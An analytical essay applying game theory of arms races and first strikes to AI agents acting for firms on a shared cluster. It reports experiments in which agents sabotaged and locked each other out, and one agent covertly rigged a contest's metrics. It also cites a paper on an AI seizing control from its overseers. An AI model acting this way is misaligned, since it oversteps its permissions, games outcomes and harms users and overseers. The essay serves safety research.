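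Even a manager who notices the bill may find it justified, because the delegate can truthfully say that the firm needs a reserve when nine other firms have one. The managers would have to compare bills to see that they are all paying for the same reason, but they might not all have to agree on what to do about it. Zagare, in *Multilateral Arms Races*, argues that a third party makes an arms race much harder to stop, but that a pause can still be rational for everyone if some of the parties would gain from pausing together. If three of the ten firms gave up their reserves, the other seven would settle at 2.5 units each in Richardson's model, or 70 machines in all. That would leave 130 of the 200 spare machines free, enough to cover all three firms if they had a bad day at the same time.

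## When fear makes it rational to strike first

A build-up on the cluster takes weeks, so the managers have some chance to notice the bill. A first strike can be over in seconds, and slower delegates may have no way to respond. To strike first, a software delegate could lock the others out by pausing their jobs, changing a shared password or taking over the scheduler. It could also grab something scarce, such as every free machine in the last three days of the quarter.

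### The burglar downstairs

The economist Thomas Schelling gives the classic account in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may suspect this of him. It seems that a small temptation to shoot could grow with every round of "he thinks I think" until one of them fires.

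Schelling asked whether this could happen to people who calculate correctly. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. These payoffs are ranked as in the Stag Hunt, also called the assurance game because a player will hold back if it has enough assurance that the others will. Schelling then gave each side a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake.

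If that probability is 20 percent for each side, a policy of restraint is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80 percent, restraint is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The dividing line is 50 percent. Below it, neither side has reason to worry that the other will attack out of fear, because each can see that the known risk is too low for that. So the fear doesn't build up step by step in the way the story of the burglar suggests.

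A spiral does appear if each of two armed men becomes more nervous, and so more likely to shoot, as he sees the other become more frightened. Schelling found a similar spiral in warning systems, which can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. If one side adjusts its system to miss fewer attacks, false alarms become more common, and a false alarm can lead it to attack the other side. The other side then has a reason to make its own system more sensitive. Both can end up worse off than if they had left their systems alone. If both sides are equally likely to attack on purpose and must have identical systems, they would both do best with no warning system.

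Delegates could easily fall into this trap. Suppose each has a rule to lock out any neighbour that seems about to do the same to it. A burst of logins at the end of the quarter might be a sign of a coming lockout or ordinary accounting work. A delegate that responds to a scare by acting on weaker signs protects its own firm a little better, but it makes an unprovoked lockout more likely, and the other nine delegates have to allow for that.

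### How much trust ten delegates need

With more than two delegates, each has to trust all the others, since a single strike may be enough to ruin its job. Let *b* be what a delegate gains by restraint, compared with striking, if all the others hold back. Let *c* be what it loses by restraint if any of them strikes. If each of the *n* − 1 others holds back with probability *p*, independently of the rest, they all hold back with probability *p*ⁿ⁻¹. Restraint pays when *b* × *p*ⁿ⁻¹ is at least *c* × (1 − *p*ⁿ⁻¹), which means

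*p*ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ *c*/(*b* + *c*).

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, the right-hand side is 0.75, so a delegate with one neighbour needs to be 75 percent sure of it. A delegate with nine neighbours needs to be about 96.9 percent sure of each, and one with 49 needs to be 99.4 percent sure. A delegate probably cannot tell a neighbour that is 96 percent reliable from one that is 98 percent reliable, yet in a cluster of ten the right choice depends on that difference.

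If the others always act alike, perhaps because they all run on the same model, the chance that all of them hold back is the same as the chance that one does, so a *p* of 0.75 is enough for any number of delegates. Suppose a delegate with nine neighbours puts *p* at 0.9. If the neighbours decide independently, all nine hold back only 39 percent of the time and the delegate should strike, but if they are identical, all nine hold back 90 percent of the time and it should not. Partial similarity helps less. If the nine share a single decision some of the time and otherwise decide independently, they must share it at least 71 percent of the time for restraint to be the better choice.

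Correlation among delegates reduces the risk when one or two can do the damage but raises it when the damage takes several, which is why it made overloads far more common in the earlier result about reserves. Suppose nine neighbours each strike 10 percent of the time. If they are independent, at least one strikes on 61 percent of occasions and at least three strike on 5 percent. If they are identical, they all strike together, so both figures are 10 percent.

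### How a few aggressors can set off the rest

So far *p* has been a given number. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how mistrust can grow out of a small doubt about the other side's motives. Two players decide at the same time whether to arm. On the cluster, arming might mean getting the power to lock the other firm out. Each player knows what arming would cost it, all things considered, but not what it would cost the other. With an advantage of 0.5 for being the only one armed and a loss of 10 for being the only one unarmed, a player's payoffs are:

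| | The other arms | The other doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm | −cost | 0.5 − cost |
| Don't arm | −10 | 0 |

A player who thinks the other will arm with probability *q* should arm if its own cost is below 0.5(1 − *q*) + 10*q*.

Suppose costs range evenly from 0 to 10. The 5 percent of players with a cost below 0.5 will arm whatever the other player does. Everyone can work this out, so *q* is at least 0.05. That makes arming worthwhile for anyone with a cost below 0.475 + 0.5 = 0.975, or 9.75 percent of players. Everyone can work that out too, which raises *q* again. The table shows this reasoning for this case and for one where costs range evenly from 0 to 20.

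| Round of reasoning | Share that arms, costs up to 10 | Share that arms, costs up to 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| Limit | 100% | 4.8% |

In the first case, 5 percent of the remaining holdouts decide to arm in each round of reasoning, before anyone has acted. This never stops, so everybody ends up arming, although 95 percent of players would have preferred that nobody did. It takes 14 rounds for half the players to decide to arm and 45 rounds for 90 percent, so delegates that think only a few steps ahead might be safer here than delegates that reason perfectly.

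The chain stops in the second case because half the players have a cost above 10 and won't arm even if they are certain that the other will. Baliga and Sjöström's original theorem excludes such players by assuming that the highest cost is below the loss, so a top cost of 10 is the limiting case of their model and 20 is outside it. Their later survey, *Causes of War* (2024), allows for such players, and its condition for a single equilibrium holds in both cases. Even with costs up to 11, where only one player in eleven would never arm, the chain stops once a third of players have armed.

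The number of delegates also matters. Suppose there are ten, and a delegate without the power to lock others out loses 10 if any of the other nine has it. With costs up to 20, the share that arms rises from 2.5 percent to 12, 35 and 49 percent in successive rounds, and ends just short of half. By then, nearly every delegate that could ever have a reason to arm has done so. With only two delegates, fewer than one in twenty delegates would arm.

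The chain depends on uncertainty about the other side's costs, not just on their average level. Suppose 5 percent of players would arm regardless and all the rest have costs between 4 and 6. The average is close to that of the first case. But a 5 percent risk justifies arming only for players with a cost below 0.975, so it gives no one except the aggressors a reason to arm. The other 95 percent can then hold back, although they would still all arm if they expected each other to. This favours delegates with similar models and mandates, provided they know they are similar.

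Talk can also break the chain. Every player wants the other to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so a promise of restraint proves little. Baliga and Sjöström show that if players with low costs of arming called themselves hawks and the rest called themselves doves, everyone would still arm. Talk works when the players with the very lowest costs pretend to be doves and only those with fairly low costs admit to being hawks. Two declared hawks then stay unarmed, a hawk and a dove both arm, and two declared doves stay unarmed unless one is lying. Players with fairly low costs admit to being hawks because they care most about knowing what the other will do. If determined aggressors are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero, though a peaceful player will occasionally face a liar. Delegates seem unlikely to find this code unaided, and it is also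 an equilibrium for both sides to ignore the messages.

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), calls it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach the good outcome of a Stag Hunt if coordination were the only obstacle, since they could simply talk. That seems right when both know they are in a Stag Hunt. But Baliga and Sjöström's players don't know this for certain, and ten delegates have more to arrange than two.

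In some conflicts, fear makes a party back down. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds that one side's aggression encourages the other's when the advantage of moving first is large and conflict does little damage. Otherwise, one side's aggression discourages the other's, as in the game of Chicken. If the operator banned both firms after any exchange of lockouts, a delegate that expected the other to lock it out might sensibly back down.

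### Fighting without mistrust

Agents could still fight even if they knew each other's aims perfectly. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can credibly promise to keep it. The threat of later retaliation, which sustains cooperation in many repeated games, doesn't help here because a dead man can't retaliate. Nor can a delegate that has permanently lost its credentials.

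Fearon works out when a first-strike advantage is large enough to rule out every peaceful bargain. Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 1. Each would win a fight with probability 0.7 if it struck first and 0.3 if it struck second, and fighting costs each side 0.1. Each then needs at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the prize to accept peace, and together they need 1.2, which is more than the prize. If fighting costs each side 0.25, each needs only 0.45 and an even split will hold. In general, no bargain holds if the difference between a side's chances of winning when it strikes first and when it strikes second, here 0.4, exceeds the two sides' combined costs. Fearon thinks this is rare and that even the leaders of 1914 did not reason this way. He suggests that the advantage of striking first more often just leaves less room for agreement.

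*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gets a similar result for an AI system and its human overseers. If the system would lose nothing by seizing control, the humans have reason to shut it down first, and no peaceful equilibrium exists. Saklakov assumes that the system is hostile, meaning it gives no weight to harming people, and that its attempt to seize control always succeeds. A loyal delegate usually has more to lose, since its firm must deal with the damages and an angry operator afterwards.

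A party strikes pre-emptively when an attack seems close. It may also strike because its rival is about to become stronger, which is known as preventive war. Suppose two firms, Ash and Birch, dispute a block of machines that provides 100 hours of computing a month for ten months. If their delegates fight over it, the winner keeps the block for the remaining months, and each side loses the equivalent of 50 hours in the fight. This month each side has a 50 percent chance of winning. Next month Ash's delegate moves to a better model, and Birch's chance drops to 20 percent.

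- If Birch's delegate fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 50 = 450 hours.
- If it waits, the most that Ash can give it this month is the whole block, 100 hours. From next month, Ash has to offer only what Birch could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 900 − 50 = 130 hours. That makes 230 at best.

So Birch's delegate strikes now, even though an even split would have given each firm 500 hours. Ash might sincerely promise to keep to such a split, but next month its delegate could get more for Ash by breaking the promise, and nobody would stop it. This can happen even if each delegate understands the other's aims perfectly. As Fearon stresses, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not fear a future attack.

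A smaller shift would not cause a fight. If Birch's chances fell only to 45 percent, Ash could compensate by giving Birch most of this month's machines. But delegates may face large shifts more often than states do, because a firm can move to a much better model overnight. Among states, Fearon finds preventive motives more common than pre-emptive ones, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

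Powell (2006) shows that the same basic mechanism lies behind preventive war, pre-emptive attack and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. Control over the cluster's scheduler would also affect future bargaining power. A delegate that hands it over to avoid a fight gives its neighbour the means to demand more next month, so the delegate may prefer to fight while it still has control.

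### When striking first makes no sense

A delegate has no reason to strike first if it can respond just as well after a neighbour has acted. Schelling notes that, contrary to the usual advice on disarmament, having more missiles can make a first strike less likely, because more of them would survive it. For a delegate, the equivalent of a surviving missile is a spare set of credentials that no neighbour can revoke.

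Protecting a neighbour can therefore be in a delegate's own interest. Schelling compares the situation to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since otherwise they can't do business together. A firm with good backups might likewise benefit from paying for a nervous neighbour's backups, because that neighbour's delegate would then have less reason to strike.

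Detection helps if it leaves time to respond. In Schelling's example, a delegate should hold back as long as the other's chance of attacking is below 1 − 0.5*Q*, where *Q* is the probability that an attack achieves surprise. If surprise always succeeds, the limit is 50 percent. If it succeeds one time in five, the limit is 90 percent, and if it never succeeds, fear of an attack is no reason to strike first. A log that somebody reads the next morning comes too late. The operator could publish every request to pause another firm's job and delay the pause by ten minutes, giving the other firm time to save its work or object. The notice should be clear enough that nobody can mistake a routine request for an attack, or the delegates will face false alarms again.

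The case for striking is also weaker when a firm can reverse its losses, though the effect is smaller in a large group. If a paused job can resume with little harm, *c* might fall from 3 to 0.1. For restraint to be rational, a delegate with one neighbour then needs to think that neighbour only 9 percent likely to hold back. A delegate with nine independent neighbours still needs to be 77 percent sure of each, because the chance that at least one will strike rises with their number. The requirement disappears only when a delegate that holds back loses nothing even if somebody strikes.

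Birch's delegate would have the same reason to attack even if it announced the attack in advance. It fights because the winner keeps the block for ten months. If the operator returned every seized machine at the end of the month, winning would be worth 100 hours instead of 1,000. An even chance of winning would then be worth 50 hours, exactly as many as the delegate gives up by fighting.

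## What happened when AI agents were set at odds

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, AI agents could shut each other out of a shared computer, and many did. It is the closest recorded case to a lockout war between delegates. Other researchers have asked language models to lead rival states or to choose moves in classic games. We learn less about delegates from those studies, but they cover more kinds of conflict.

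### Three agents and one program

In each episode, three copies of one Claude model worked on separate virtual machines (simulated computers). All three were told to translate the same Python program, on a fourth machine, but each had a different target language. No agent knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and observed each episode for four hours. It got the idea from similar behaviour it had seen in real use.

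An agent in this position installs its version of the program and later finds a different version running. All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, even though another agent could simply have been given a different instruction. They began to protect their own work and sabotage everyone else's. They disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's.

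A copy of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's more capable models, considered taking away the other agents' access. It called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. So an agent can suspect that its opponents are harmless and still see a reason to attack them. The agents also had administrator rights on the shared machine, which made attacking easy. They were in something like Jervis's doubly dangerous case, and the conflict might have been much milder if an operator had withheld those rights.

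Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- force, where one agent locks the others out
- passivity, where all but one give up
- truce, where all of them agree on a way to end the conflict
- no settlement

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

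Many of the truces began when agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left notes apologising for what they had done, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not. Herz thought adversaries could come to understand each other in this way, while Butterfield did not expect them to. But the agents reached this understanding only after the sabotage, and not every model did.

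The 98 percent also includes some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in which one agent first won by force, then gave the others their access back and agreed to a truce, because Anthropic counts these runs by how they ended. It notes that the Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict, and that more capable models can use force more quickly. On the cluster, an hour's lockout on payroll day would do damage even if the agent apologized afterward.

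Anthropic suspects that the models differ in how well they consider what others are thinking and predict how others will react. It blames the long conflicts between copies of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on a recurring failure to consider the others' goals. This explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and the experiment didn't vary this ability separately.

### Whom a truce serves

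In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament in which each agent wrote its own version of the program and the fastest version won. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript conceded gracefully, abandoning their users' instructions.

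A contest is a reasonable way to settle a dispute over something indivisible. If a fight would wreck the program, each of the three agents does better with a one-in-three chance of getting its language. But this contest wasn't fair, and the users may not have chosen their languages for speed. A firm might ask for Go because its programmers know it. The losing agents acted as though their users would accept the result of a race, which was also a guess about what those users wanted. An agent that acts on such guesses can concede too much as well as take too much.

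This truce gave the user who wanted Rust what they had asked for. Whoever owned the program got a working version and an end to the sabotage. The other two users got nothing they had asked for, and nobody had consulted them. If the agents had instead stopped, left the program running in Python and reported the conflict, the users could have decided which instructions to follow. Anthropic counts both outcomes as truces, so the 98 percent figure doesn't show how often the principals had a say.

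If firms can choose their delegates, a further problem arises, because a firm gains from a delegate that is good at rigging tournaments, especially if the other delegates accept defeat. Delegates might then bargain hard over the rules instead of resorting to sabotage. That would be an improvement, but it would still favour the firm with the most cunning delegate.

### Which of the seven steps it tests

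| Step | In Anthropic's experiment |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Mandates leave much open | Partly. The instructions named a language but didn't cover what to do about rivals. |
| 2. Delegates infer that their principals want more resources and security | Hardly tested. The main goal was explicit, though the agents chose the lockouts themselves. |
| 3. One delegate's gain is another's loss | Built in, because three agents were changing one program. |
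| 4. Delegates move alike | Built in, because all three ran on one model. There were no mixed groups to compare. |
| 5. Purposes are uncertain | Yes. Agents mistook conflicting instructions for hostility. |
| 6. Delegates build up or strike first | Yes. They escalated, often to lockouts. |
| 7. No principal asked for the result | True of the sabotage, although the users did ask for incompatible things. |

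The experiment is good evidence for steps 5 and 6. No user had told an agent to attack anyone, and the task was ordinary programming work. But the agents would have had a reason to fight even if they had understood each other perfectly from the start. An agent ordered to use Rust has a reason to stop a neighbour ordered to use Go, even if it knows the neighbour is only following orders. By Jervis's standard, the conflict was largely rivalry, made worse by a security dilemma.

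Many fights ended in truces once the agents understood each other's instructions, although nobody had changed those instructions. So misreading, and with it the security dilemma, probably accounted for a good part of the escalation. We can't tell from the experiment whether agents with compatible goals would have started fighting merely because each inferred that its principal would want more.

### Language models in charge of states

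Simulated wars between states look closer to a security dilemma, since the players arm, threaten and guess at each other's plans. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example. In each run, eight agents using the same model each led a country for 14 simulated days. Every day an agent could take up to three actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and send any number of messages. The study tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios.

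All five models built up their armed forces in every scenario, including a neutral one in which nobody had attacked anyone, even though disarming was an option and would have improved their political stability. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's escalation score rose to about 2.6 times its starting value, and about 0.2 percent of its actions were nuclear attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in that scenario.

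A rise in armaments isn't necessarily a spiral, because each country may have wanted a military margin whether or not the others armed. Testing whether the agents were reacting to each other would require holding seven countries' forces constant and measuring how much the eighth still armed. Fear also wasn't the only motive. One GPT-3.5 agent, which represented a country called Red, launched a full nuclear attack on a country that had acquired nuclear weapons, partly to remove the threat and partly to "establish Red's dominance in the region".

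Rivera and colleagues wrote some countries as powers that wanted to change the world order, and they acknowledge that they didn't sufficiently study agents without conflicting goals. Their experiment therefore leaves open the same question as Anthropic's, and it used models that are now very old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, each side assessed its opponent, predicted its next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Occasionally an accident made a nuclear-level action more severe than the model had chosen,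 and only that model knew about the accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

The outcome still depended a great deal on who was playing. These are three games from the same scenario, a test of each side's standing with its allies:

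| Players | Most extreme action | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude and Gemini | Threat to destroy major cities | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and a copy of itself | Announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration | 40 turns |

Each row is only one game, but the last one shows that conditions that seem likely to cause a spiral don't always do so, even though one of the GPT-5.2 players was slowly losing territory throughout. Copies of the same model did not reliably avoid escalation. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4, but in a different scenario, so we can't tell from these games which model is less likely to escalate against a copy of itself.

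GPT-5.2's restraint led it to lose all four of its games without a deadline against the other models, which learned that they could escalate without much risk. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its typical peak action rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to the brink of all-out nuclear war. Payne points out that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change. Still, the change is a reason not to assume that a delegate that has been restrained for ten weeks will stay restrained in the eleventh, if all its firm's accounts close that week.

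Recognising a spiral didn't always lead to de-escalation either. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, called this a classic security dilemma, and de-escalated. In another, it recognised "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" but then chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, because it thought backing down would show every rival that pressure worked.

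### Were the models only playing a part?

A model trained on a great deal of writing about the Cold War may simply give a crisis game the dramatic ending that seems to fit. The prompts in this study make that easy. In one scenario, the models are told that whoever strikes first will probably survive and that failing to act pre-emptively means certain destruction. One of the two leaders has a reputation for being unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and one side in every game has the role of aggressor. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude cited "my role as aggressor" and the prompt's warning that the opportunity might not return as reasons to press its advantage.

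The scoring also rewards escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory, and it gains more when the gap between the two actions is larger. A player that makes concessions will usually lose territory, so it's less surprising that none did.

Payne replies that the same profiles and scenarios produced very different behaviour in the three models, and that each model kept its style whichever country it led. So the setup didn't determine everything, but it can still steer every model into conflict while leaving room for differences in style. The variation is good evidence that models have different dispositions in a crisis, but weak evidence that any of them would turn an ordinary task into one.

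The objection has limits, because a delegate also gets a role from its principal. If a firm tells its delegate to be a tenacious negotiator who never gives ground, the delegate may play that role with real permissions, and the other firms' jobs will still stop. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which tests how agents respond to conditions from international relations theory, does not claim that they behave as states do. This matters less for delegates than for diplomats, because the question here is how the software itself behaves.

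Such results may also not repeat consistently. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what to do in 151 scenarios written by experts, half of them about escalation. They varied which country had to decide, added alarming sentences to some versions and put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the country was North Korea, and the alarming sentences raised the rate for three models.

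These percentages are far lower than the 95 percent of games in which nuclear weapons went off, but the two aren't comparable. A game has two players and many turns, and one attack by either player is enough for it to count. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision with no opponent to respond. The low rate of agreement in their study is more of a problem for the crisis games, because each pair of rival models played only six games, spread over several scenarios, and a second run might have gone quite differently.

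### Choices in classic games

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models' choices on a larger scale. They used a language model to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of a classic game from game theory. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Each of fifteen models played against copies of itself, and the models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61 percent of the time.

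The Stag Hunt is the relevant game for delegates whose principals all rank the same outcome first. The table compares it with the Prisoner's Dilemma for some of the models:

| Model | Best joint outcome, Prisoner's Dilemma | Best joint outcome, Stag Hunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
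| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Greed can explain defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in a Stag Hunt. Gemini 3 Flash seems to defect when it gains from doing so and cooperate when its interests align with those of others. GPT-5.2 appears to defect more as a precaution against defection by others, and the argument about delegates describes a cluster full of agents that behave this way. This reading is tentative because the stories differ from game to game, and GPT-5.2 may have been responding to how the Stag Hunt stories described the safe option.

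The 57 percent average doesn't seem reassuring for ten delegates, since it comes from games between only two players, both copies of the same model. When different models played each other, they did 6 points worse on average across all the games, and most of that loss fell on the most cooperative models. This fits the nuclear games, where GPT-5.2 kept the peace with its copy but not with the other models. So the truces between copies of Mythos 5 may not be a good guide to what would happen if one of the three agents were an Opus 4.6.

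The wording affected the models' choices here too. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models chose the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. When they removed the story and left only the numbers, the models made the selfish choice in about nine out of ten Prisoner's Dilemmas. An AI agent that receives its firm's interests as a table of costs might therefore cooperate less than one that receives a description of the firm and its neighbours.

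Several remedies helped when the prompt described them. With six models, a trusted mediator who recommended a move to each player raised the share of best outcomes from 62 to about 93 percent, while binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. In Chicken, where the worst outcome is a crash because neither player swerves, crashes rose from 6 percent to 26 percent when the players could exchange messages, and to 38 percent with contracts, because a model that expected the other to swerve often went straight ahead. A delegate that publicly promises to give way might make the lockout it wants to avoid more likely.

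In the stories, however, each player is told how both sides rank the outcomes. Delegates on a cluster would have to guess the other side's ranking, and wrong guesses are a large part of the security dilemma. Each player also chooses only once, with no chance to see the other's choice and respond.

Business simulations have longer interactions but put the agents in competition from the start. In Vending-Bench Arena, each agent runs its own vending machine and competes for the same customers. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game were told to maximise their own profits. An agent that deceives a rival in such a game may be going too far in pursuit of its goal, but the game's setup explains why it competes, without a theory of inferred interests.

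### An experiment that would test the argument

None of these experiments combines an open mandate, compatible goals and a scarce good that the agents share. The cluster would be a simple setting for such an experiment. Ten agents would each get the same instruction, to keep their firm's jobs on time at reasonable cost, and would then work through a simulated quarter. The prompt would not mention rivals, threats or winning. The experimenter could check that the goals are compatible by having a single program schedule all ten firms' jobs and confirming that every firm does better than it would if everyone hoarded.

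The first measurement is how much reserve one delegate books among nine harmless neighbours, which can be simple scripts that never book a reserve. Anything it books then reflects its own inference about what the firm would want. Single agents seldom took unneeded shortcuts in workplace tests, so the delegate might book nothing, which would cast doubt on step 2 of the argument.

Next, the scripted neighbours would hold reserves of a fixed size. Suppose that a delegate books 4 machines when its neighbours hold none and 22 when each of them holds 20. It has added 18 machines in response to 20, or 0.9 for each machine that every neighbour holds. If ten delegates all react like this, their reserves settle at 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 machines each, far more than the cluster has to spare. If the delegate books only 14 in the second case, the reaction is 0.5 and the reserves settle at 8 each. The experimenter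 can use this simple test to forecast how ten real delegates will behave, then put them together to check the forecast.

A delegate might book more because fewer machines are free. To rule this out, the experimenter could enlarge the cluster by as many machines as the scripts reserve. If the delegate still raises its own reserve, it is reacting to its neighbours and not to the shortage. The experimenter could test threatening permissions in the same way. In some runs, a scripted neighbour would have the right to pause other firms' jobs but never use it, and the experimenter would record whether the delegate asks for the same right, pauses the neighbour first or checks with its own manager.

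Experiments should also vary the number of delegates and how similar they are. Groups of two, six and ten would show whether a build-up grows with numbers as Richardson's equations predict. Groups that all run on one model could be compared with mixed groups, but each model would first need to be tested with copies of itself. Otherwise a mixed group might look calmer only because it included a calm model. The spread between runs matters as much as the average, because correlation would show up in the spread.

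Such a study would need about 140 runs per condition to distinguish reliably between lockouts in 5 percent of runs and in 15 percent. Even if 120 runs produced no lockouts, the true rate could still be around 2.5 percent, which is high for something that might happen every quarter. Testing every combination of three versions of the mandate, two cluster sizes, three group sizes, single or mixed models, and permissions present or absent would take 72 conditions and about 10,000 runs. Starting from one standard case and changing one factor at a time would take only eight conditions and about 1,100 runs, but it would miss effects that appear only when two factors change together.

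People would also have to take part, because only they can say what a principal wants. Real managers could see their own delegate's reserve and its cost, and say whether they approve. They could then see the bills of all ten firms and answer again. If most managers approve at first but then wish that no firm had a reserve, the delegates have understood their principals correctly and still produced a result that most of them did not want.

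## Where the comparison with states holds and where it fails

Experiments with AI agents are still few, so most of the argument about delegates rests on theory developed for states. That theory is useful only if a delegate's position resembles a government's.

The comparison with states holds in some ways. Like a government, a delegate has to guess what other delegates intend. A permission granted for a harmless reason can remain after that reason is gone and be used to do harm, just as an army raised for defence can later invade. In both cases, a conflict can break out that none of the people represented wanted.

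### States also act through agents

Even the delegate's basic position, acting for someone else on incomplete instructions, is familiar from the history of war. On 28 July 1914, Russia's leaders announced that they would mobilise part of their army against Austria, to back up their warning that Russia would fight if Austria invaded Serbia. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) recounts that their officers then told them that no plan for a partial mobilisation existed, and that improvising one would disrupt the railway timetables and make it hard to mobilise against Germany later. The leaders now had to either mobilise the whole army or back down, and on 30 July they chose to mobilise it.

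The civilians made the final decision, but their officers had fixed the options long before. Van Evera thinks the officers probably left the smaller plan unprepared because they thought it too dangerous to use, and he cites suggestions that they exaggerated how hard it would be to improvise. None of this required disloyalty, and a delegate could similarly limit its principal's options without meaning to. If it spends a quarter arranging all its firm's jobs around a reserve of 40 machines, a manager who wants to give up the reserve may find that payroll can no longer run without it.

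A principal may also approve a step without understanding how it will look to others. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently thought that Russia could mobilise without Germany finding out at once. He didn't realise that the order would go up on red posters in the streets.

Van Evera warns against blaming the war on Russia's rigid plans, because Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned that Russia had partially mobilised, before it knew of the full mobilisation. So the episode is good evidence that agents can narrow their principals' choices, but weaker evidence that a more flexible plan would have kept the peace.

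Agents can also have different stakes from the people they represent. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) measures this by dividing a leader's share of the gains from war by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader who would get 6 percent of the gains but owns only 2 percent of the wealth at risk has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war the way the whole country would.

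If both leaders have a bias of 1, one side can always pay the other enough to avoid war, as long as it can trust the other to keep the bargain. War destroys wealth, so there is more to share if nobody fights. If a leader is biased enough, no payment the other side would accept can prevent the war.

A delegate can be biased in much the same way as a ruler who takes a share of the spoils, even though it takes none itself. If it has learned to give weight to late jobs but not to quarrels with other firms, it will be more willing to fight than its managers would be. This fault comes from how somebody designed or instructed the delegate, and the firm can usually correct it, unlike a country with a biased ruler.

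### Asking the principal

A firm's managers can answer a delegate's questions, narrow its mandate or recall it. If a delegate is unsure whether its firm wants a reserve, it can ask them. If they say no, one sentence in the mandate may be enough to stop the delegate from keeping one, since short reminders have reduced forbidden shortcuts in workplace tests.

One limit of the comparison is that AI agents can act much faster than states. In 1914 governments had some time to think. Russia ordered its general mobilisation at 6 p.m. on 30 July. According to Van Evera, Berlin had reliable confirmation at 11.45 the next morning and ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m. He estimates that a state could gain at most two to four days by mobilising first. An AI agent can lock out other agents in a second, before any manager has read a message.

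The number of decisions is just as serious a limit. If a delegate makes 500 decisions a day and a manager needs two minutes for each, approving them all would take almost 17 hours. Asking about only ten would take 20 minutes, but the delegate would have to know which ten matter, and the booking that starts a build-up may look routine. A simple rule might work better than the delegate's judgement. For example, the rule could require the delegate to ask before it holds more than its current jobs need, touches another firm's work, or does anything it can't undo.

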